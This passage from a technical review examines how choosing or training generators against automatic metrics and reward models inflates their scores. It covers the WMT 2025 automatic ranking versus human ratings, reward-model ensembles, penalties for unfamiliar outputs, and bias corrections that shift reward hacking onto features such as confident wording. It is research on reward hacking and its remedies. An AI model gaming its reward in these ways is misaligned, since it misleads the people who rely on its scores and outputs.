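| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, adjusted | 0.828 | 0.685 |

None of the other single metrics was more accurate than COMET, even though COMET had been used to choose Tower-v2's translations. The usual advice to evaluate with a different metric would not have helped on average. CometKiwi and XCOMET-XL had identical results to four decimal places in ten of the 11 language pairs, probably because both ranked Tower-v2 above every other system with almost complete confidence.

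The correction helped very little. Over all pairings, adjusted COMET had an accuracy of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. The gain was larger against the strongest systems, where evaluation matters most, but it was still under 0.01. For English–Ukrainian, the correction reduced accuracy from 0.814 to 0.715. Adjusted COMET was best or tied for best in five language pairs. chrF, the worst metric on average, was best in four, including English–Japanese, where it reached 0.766 and adjusted COMET only 0.602.

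Accuracy over all pairings rose to 0.866 when the method used only reference-based metrics as input and was trained on translations from all the other systems. With only overlap metrics as input, accuracy never exceeded 0.651. The 0.866 is the highest result among 18 versions that the researchers tested against the same human ratings, so it probably overstates how accurate the method would be on new data.

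### The automatic ranking at WMT 2025

The WMT 2025 translation contest tested on a larger scale whether combining several metrics solves the problem. Before human raters evaluated the systems, the organisers ranked them with an automatic score called AutoRank. For most language pairs, AutoRank combined five scores: CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Both judges used the GEMBA-ESA prompt and had no reference translation.

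As Kocmi and colleagues describe, the organisers first averaged each metric's scores for a system over the whole test set. To put the metrics on a common scale, they converted the average $x_s$ of system $s$ to

$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}}{\text{best}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

so that a few very bad systems could not compress the differences among the rest. They then averaged $z_s$ over the five metrics with equal weights, and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got $N$, the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the other metrics work for those languages.

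Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system built on a seven-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters then evaluated 16 pairs. They scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 14 of them, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The table shows some of the results on the 0–100 ESA scale. A range of ranks means that the raters' scores didn't clearly separate those places. The ranking includes the human translation.

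| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 2 | 83.4 | 1 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 4–7 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
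| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 4 |

The automatic ranking wrongly placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but it was still a good system. It shared the top ranks for English–Korean and English–Italian, and it was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs. Its metric scores reflected real quality but were too high, as the shared-error formula predicts.

Some of the human rankings are less certain than others. On texts that every annotator rated, their scores correlated at only 0.28 for English–Japanese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Averaging over nearly 400 ratings per system removes much of that noise. In a separate check of 40 English–Serbian documents, one researcher marked errors and especially natural phrasing, and again put Shy-hunyuan-MT near the top, behind Gemini.

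### Training on one version, ranking with another

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from Shy-hunyuan-MT's training. Its developers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. They scored the outputs with XCOMET-XXL and with the GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek V3. The organisers mention no reranking in their summary of the system, so this would be indirect interference. AutoRank then used a smaller XCOMET and the GEMBA approach with other language models, so two of its three metric families had already influenced the system.

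If that explanation is right, indirect interference isn't always mild. Pombal and colleagues found that it was weaker than direct interference when developers only filtered training data. Reinforcement learning optimises the metric much more directly, and so did the training that led to BLEURT's hotel text.

Training on metrics probably isn't the whole explanation. For English–Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first on chrF++, although people gave it 4.8 out of 100 and the best system, Gemini, only 9.8. For Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Several systems that the summary doesn't link to any metric, including a commercial online translator, also scored below 5.

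*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for Egyptian Arabic, which show how an error shared by several metrics can decide a combined ranking. MetricX scores are negative here, so values closer to zero are better.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
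| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | -5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | -7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | -7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | -8.5 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT far ahead of the systems that people liked best. These metrics made up three fifths of the ranking, so an error they shared outweighed the judges' scores. GPT-4.1's five highest-scoring systems were the same five that people rated highest, though in a different order. But it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points where people gave 3.2, so it was much better at ranking the systems than at measuring how bad some translations were.

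### What happened to systems that used selection

Other entrants chose their outputs with metrics, and the human ratings of their systems varied. Laniqo, a nine-billion-parameter system, used MBR decoding and quality estimation. For English–Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, 0.608, ahead of Gemini's 0.574. Human raters gave Laniqo 66.1 points and Gemini 88.7, placing Laniqo in the bottom three of the 20 entries they rated. GPT-4.1 had given Laniqo the lowest score of those 20, so this time an LLM judge did show that the XCOMET-XL score was inflated.

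Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system, also used MBR decoding and quality estimation, but raters placed it first for English–Chinese. For English–Japanese, it scored 85.7, almost the same as Gemini. *Contrastive ESA* later collected new ratings with three translations on screen at once, and the two systems were again within a point of each other. Systems that use metric-based selection can therefore produce very good translations. Neither case isolates the effect of selection, because the systems also differ in their models and training.

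The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. They first took the top eight in the category for small open models, then filled the remaining places with the next-best systems by AutoRank. A system that scored too low on the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation, and its automatic rank then became its official result.

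### Reserving metrics for evaluation

Pombal and colleagues suggest that contest organisers divide metrics into two groups, one for development and one only for evaluation. They warn that a clean split is hard because many metrics are correlated for reasons other than translation quality. The results for Czech and Egyptian Arabic suggest that an LLM judge can complement trained metrics when developers have not optimised against it. But at WMT 2025, some teams did optimise against one such judge, GEMBA-ESA, by using it as a reward model, although the organisers had included it partly to reduce bias towards systems that rerank.

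The choice of judge model also matters when systems are compared without human ratings. *Hy-MT3* introduces an LLM-judge metric called TransRubric and averages its scores from two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Across four translation benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning scored highest, at 94.1, about two points ahead of the next system. When GPT-OSS-120B scored the same systems with GEMBA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may have been biased towards its own translations, or the two metrics may measure different qualities, and a third automatic score would not necessarily show which explanation is right.

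The next contest, WMT26 (2026), dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers planned to have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones, though they kept the option of removing the worst unconstrained systems if there were too many. The 2025 comparison therefore can't be repeated directly for 2026, and it is unclear whether the gap persisted. The 2026 metric results are only indirect evidence. XCOMET-XXL's agreement with people on ranking systems was 0.822, lower than chrF's. This could be because systems were tuned on learned metrics or because the references were machine-made.

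Human evaluation is also becoming faster. In *Contrastive ESA*, showing annotators three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per translated segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. It also reduced the average difference between annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

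## Which changes to the selection rule limit the damage?

A developer whose metric overrates some outputs can generate fewer candidates, but this also gives up part of the gain from selection. Four other remedies keep the large pool and change the score used to rank the candidates.

| Remedy | Score that ranks the candidates | Tested in | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging metrics | Mean of several metrics' scores | Selection and training | Other models, correct answers |
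| Penalising unfamiliar outputs | Metric score minus a penalty for unusual text | Selection | Correct answers |
| Favouring typical outputs | Metric score plus a bonus for resembling the other samples | Selection and training | Other models |
| Correcting a known bias | Metric score minus the estimated effect of a feature such as length | Selection and training | Correct answers, other models |

"Training" means using the scores to adjust the generator's weights, which can exploit a metric's faults much more than selection does. None of the experiments below used human raters. The evidence from human raters for combining metrics comes from translation, where rank averaging improved on Gemini's greedy output.

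### Averaging several metrics

Averaging helps if the metrics make different mistakes. Suppose that $J$ metrics score each candidate, and that each score is again the sum of true quality $V$, a shared error $S$ and the metric's own error $A_j$. The average score of candidate $i$ is

$$\bar U_i=V_i+S_i+\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}A_{ij}$$

If all these parts are independent and normal, with standard deviations $\sigma$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$, the average score's error has variance $\tau^2+\alpha^2/J$. Choosing the best of $n$ candidates then raises expected quality by

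$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2+\alpha^2/J}}\,M(n)$$

Adding metrics shrinks $\alpha^2/J$ towards zero but leaves $\tau^2$ unchanged. The table shows the gain in points for eight candidates when $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ are both 5. The shared error $\tau$ is 5 in the middle column and 0 in the last.

| Metrics averaged | Gain with a shared error | Gain without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
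| 5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same limit as an effective number of metrics. If the errors of any two metrics have correlation $c$, averaging $J$ metrics reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)c}$$

At $c=0.5$, five metrics count as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of metrics counts as more than two. When Afrin and Shihab tested panels of four learned judges, each panel counted as about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own random errors look like an error that the whole panel shares.

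An error shared by all the metrics moves every score by the same amount, so checking how much the metrics disagree doesn't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure it. If true quality rose by any quantity that varies among the candidates, such as how confident they sound, and every metric's error fell by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Telling whether confident answers are better or all the metrics overrate them therefore takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or verified answers.

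They also prove a guarantee for a finite pool. If the average score's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen candidate's expected quality is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln n}$$

below that of the best candidate in the pool. The bound grows slowly with $n$, but it is very loose. For the five metrics with a shared error in the table, it allows a loss of 22 points, while the actual expected loss is 2.3. In their simulations with normal errors, the loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. Nor does the guarantee cover metrics that occasionally make enormous errors, which is where large pools do the most harm.

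### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested averaging on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chat assistant's replies. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. From each they made five reward models, again changing only the seed, and they repeated this at three model sizes. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest ones, accuracy in predicting which of two summaries people preferred averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

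When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model, and 26% of the time if they came from different ones.

Reward models from the same pretrained model also shared errors. On the reward model that chose it, the chosen summary scored an average of 2.21 higher than a single sample. The improvement was 1.96 on other reward models from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 on those from different pretrained models. Checking with a closely related reward model therefore showed only about half as much inflation as checking with a less related one.

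The researchers then averaged five reward models at a time. They chose each output from 64 summaries or 32 replies, and the table shows how often it beat an ordinary sample, according to a larger reward model.

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
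| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Averaging helped in every row, and it helped more when the pretraining differed. But the larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 3-billion-parameter models using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as the judge. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Different pretraining had a significant advantage only for summaries.

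An ensemble isn't always the best use of computing power. Running five models of 770 million parameters takes slightly more of it than running one model of 3 billion. The ensemble did about as well as the single large model on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on replies (79.2% against 77.9%).

How the scores are combined seems to matter less than which metrics are used. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. The mean is also simpler to use. With preference data, each reward model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. These shifts don't affect rankings by the mean, but they can distort rankings by the median or the minimum, so the researchers had to add a training term to keep the scores comparable.

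Afrin and Shihab compared similar rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Five judges scored 32 answers per problem from a very small generator. Selecting by the plain mean of their scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the mean. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, and every rule selected a wrong answer for most of those.

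Averaging also failed to remove faults that all the reward models shared. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train generators to score well on an ensemble. About 8% of the replies in the preference data contained lists, but after training roughly half of the chat assistant's replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the researchers instead trained for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers. The same changes appeared when they trained on single members of the ensemble.

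In these experiments, training moved the outputs much further from the generator's usual ones than best-of-$n$ did. But an ensemble of reward models that overrates lists will also favour them when it chooses from a pool. The reward models all learned from the same preference data, so they can all make the same errors on text unlike that data.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Another remedy lowers the score of any output on which the metric may be unreliable. Researchers call this pessimism. Yu and colleagues propose a version that needs only one reward model and no new human labels:

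1. Sample ordinary answers from the generator for a set of training prompts.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record the activations in one of its middle layers, which are numbers that represent the text.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations.
4. For each new candidate, compute the squared prediction error $a(x,y)$. A large error suggests that the text is unlike the training answers.
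5. Return the candidate with the highest penalised score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\left[r(x,y_i)-\lambda\,a(x,y_i)\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size and at 512.

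| Ranked by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell as the pool grew, most severely on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty reduced this decline on all three sets. But on the two sets the penalty had not been trained on, it worked better alone than with the reward model, so a better metric would have been the more useful remedy there.

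Part of the improvement came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set form, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers to the easier problems were correct but didn't follow it. In one example, the reward model scored 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, and the top one was long, wrong and badly formatted. The penalty on unusual text moved it down to 996th place. Such a penalty can raise measured accuracy just by removing badly formatted answers, which a simple program could also do.

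The second network must predict ordinary text well but strange text poorly. When Yu and colleagues gave it the reward model's full architecture, its prediction error halved, but accuracy at 512 candidates was slightly lower than with most of the simpler networks. They suggest it had become too good at predicting unfamiliar answers. Using a random network's activations as the target also worked poorly, and accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

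### Why a penalty can help

Yu and colleagues prove that pessimism helps in a simplified case. Describe each output by a list of normally distributed numbers. Some of them determine its true quality $V$. The rest, written $z$, have nothing to do with quality, but the reward model counts them anyway, with weights $b$:

$$r=V+b\cdot z$$

When a metric has independent normal error, best-of-$n$ achieves a fixed share $\rho$ of the possible gain. It therefore falls short of the best candidate by $(1-\rho)\sigma M(n)$, which grows with the number of candidates.

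Now subtract $\lambda\lVert z\rVert$, where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the vector $z$ and $\lambda$ is at least $\lVert b\rVert$. The penalised score $L$ can then never exceed true quality, because $b\cdot z$ is at most $\lVert b\rVert\lVert z\rVert$. Let $p$ be the candidate with the highest penalised score and $*$ the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

$$V_p\ge L_p\ge L_*=V_*+b\cdot z_*-\lambda\lVert z_*\rVert$$

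Since $z$ is independent of quality, the best candidate's $z$ has the same distribution as any other candidate's, and $b\cdot z_*$ is zero on average. The expected shortfall is therefore at most $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert$, whatever the size of the pool.

Suppose that quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that $z$ is a single number. Plain best-of-$n$ then falls short by 2.1 points with eight candidates and by 4.7 with 1,000. The penalised rule is guaranteed to fall short by at most 4.0 points, which is less than plain best-of-$n$'s shortfall only above about 190 candidates. The penalised rule's actual shortfall may be smaller than 4.0.

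The proof differs from the experiments in two important ways. It assumes that the answers used to train the penalty contain none of the irrelevant features $z$, whereas Yu and colleagues drew those answers from the same generator as the candidates. Also, in the proof's theoretical model, plain best-of-$n$ improves more slowly than it could as the pool grows but never gets worse, so the model doesn't explain the falls in accuracy in the table.

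### Limiting the overall shift

A developer can also limit how far selection moves the whole distribution of outputs, without judging which individual outputs are suspicious. Suppose the only thing known about a metric is its root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ on ordinary outputs. Selection makes some outputs more likely, and the metric may be much worse on those. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the chosen outputs is at most

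$$\epsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far selection has shifted the distribution. To compute it, divide each output's probability after selection by its probability before, average the square of this ratio over ordinary outputs, and subtract 1. In best-of-$n$, the winner's metric percentile $w$ has density $nw^{n-1}$, so

$$1+\chi^2=\int_0^1 n^2w^{2n-2}\,dw=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

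The worst-case error therefore grows roughly as $\epsilon\sqrt{n/2}$. If $\epsilon$ is 5 points, the limit is about 10 points with eight candidates and 112 with 1,000. On a 100-point scale, a limit of 112 guarantees nothing. If the errors were normally distributed, the growth would be far slower. The bound is high because it covers the case where the metric's few large errors all fall on the outputs it ranks highest.

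*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) presents a selection rule that keeps this divergence small. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each candidate at random with a probability that depends on its score. Yu and colleagues report that the rule is provably optimal if the metric's average squared error on ordinary outputs is small, and that its results did not get worse as the pool grew. But for most of the generators and reward models Huang's team tried, the rule struggled to beat plain best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen pool size. Yu and colleagues, who offer their own penalty as an alternative, consider the rule too cautious because it discourages all unusual outputs equally, including good ones that the metric scores correctly.

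### Favouring typical outputs

MBR decoding already favours candidates that resemble the other samples. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add this preference to best-of-$n$:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{i}\left[r(x,y_i)+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(y_i,y_j)\right]$$

The rule picks the answer with the highest sum of its reward and $\beta$ times its average utility, where the utility $u$ is the similarity between two answers' embeddings. If $\beta$ is zero, the rule is ordinary best-of-$n$, and if $\beta$ is very large, it is MBR decoding. Suppose that one answer has a reward of 3.0 and an average similarity of 0.3, while another has a reward of 2.6 and an average similarity of 0.8. At $\beta=0.5$ the rule picks the first, which scores 3.15 to the second's 3.00. At $\beta=1$ it picks the second,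 which scores 3.4 to the first's 3.3.

The bonus should work because average similarity measures how close an answer is to the centre of the samples. Jinnai and colleagues reduced each answer's embedding to ten numbers and found that average similarity correlated at -0.85 with distance from the centre. An answer's log-probability was almost unrelated to that distance. One reason is that log-probability depends on exact wording, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as different outputs. A bonus based on log-probability barely improved on best-of-$n$.

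The test of the combined rule used 128 answers per instruction from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three reward models of modest quality chose the answers, and a stronger one, Eurus, judged them. For answers to the same instruction, the weaker models' rankings correlated with Eurus's at 0.32 to 0.40 on average. The combined rule beat both best-of-$n$ and MBR decoding in most settings.

The rule worked best with poor metrics. It had little or no advantage when the choosing and judging reward models agreed closely (a correlation of 0.66), or when the choosing model was trained on 4,000 comparisons labelled in the same way as the judge's training data. The rule also needs some trusted scores for setting $\beta$. Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus's scores on separate prompts, so they tuned the rule to the same judge that later evaluated it. Scores on ten prompts were enough for the rule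 to beat best-of-$n$.

In a training experiment, generators learned to prefer the answer that a selection rule chose over the one with the lowest reward. Generators trained on the combined rule's choices scored higher on Eurus than those trained on best-of-$n$'s choices.

Like MBR decoding, the bonus doesn't help when most of the samples share a mistake. In the GSM8K test by Afrin and Shihab, only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so a bonus for resembling the rest could easily favour a wrong one. The bonus also lowers the rank of good but unusual answers. The size of this effect depends on the utility, since MBR decoding with BLEURT chose uncommon wording that professional translators preferred to beam search's output.

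### Correcting a known bias

Subtracting points for length to correct a reward model that favours long answers can make another bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe and name this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

An invented example shows how it happens in selection. A metric's score is the sum of true quality, length and confident wording, each with a standard deviation of 1. Quality is independent of the other two. The developer removes length from the score and chooses the best of eight candidates. With generator A, longer answers contain more hedging and so sound less confident (correlation -0.5). With generator B, longer answers sound more confident (correlation 0.5). The table shows how many standard deviations the chosen answer is from the average one.

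| Generator and score | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original score | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, length removed | 1.01 | -0.50 | 1.01 |
| B, original score | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| B, length removed | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

For generator A, correcting the score for length does not improve quality, and it doubles the bias towards confidence because the original score's bias towards length had partly offset it. For generator B, the same correction raises the gain in quality by 41% and slightly reduces the bias towards confidence.

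Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that the same metric and correction can succeed with one generator and fail with another, even when every score on a fixed set of test answers is identical. Knowing the true quality of those answers would not help, because the outcome depends on how the features vary together in the outputs the developer selects or trains on.

Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, with or without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues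 argue that it discouraged hedging, which takes extra words. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning.

They also re-tested two published corrections in selection, using best-of-$n$ with five reward models. One estimates how scores vary with length across all answers and subtracts that trend. It cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the bias remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

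The effect on quality was mixed. In a length-adjusted automatic comparison on AlpacaEval, results got worse for two reward models and better for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The second correction, which removes the bias from the reward model's internal activations, still improved results for four of the five. In this test, Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the failures could come from new biases or from overcorrection.

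A review of 30 published works on correcting biases in metrics found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved to another feature. The review recommends running the corrected metric in best-of-$n$ or a short training run, with at least two different generators, and measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even then, the bias may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.
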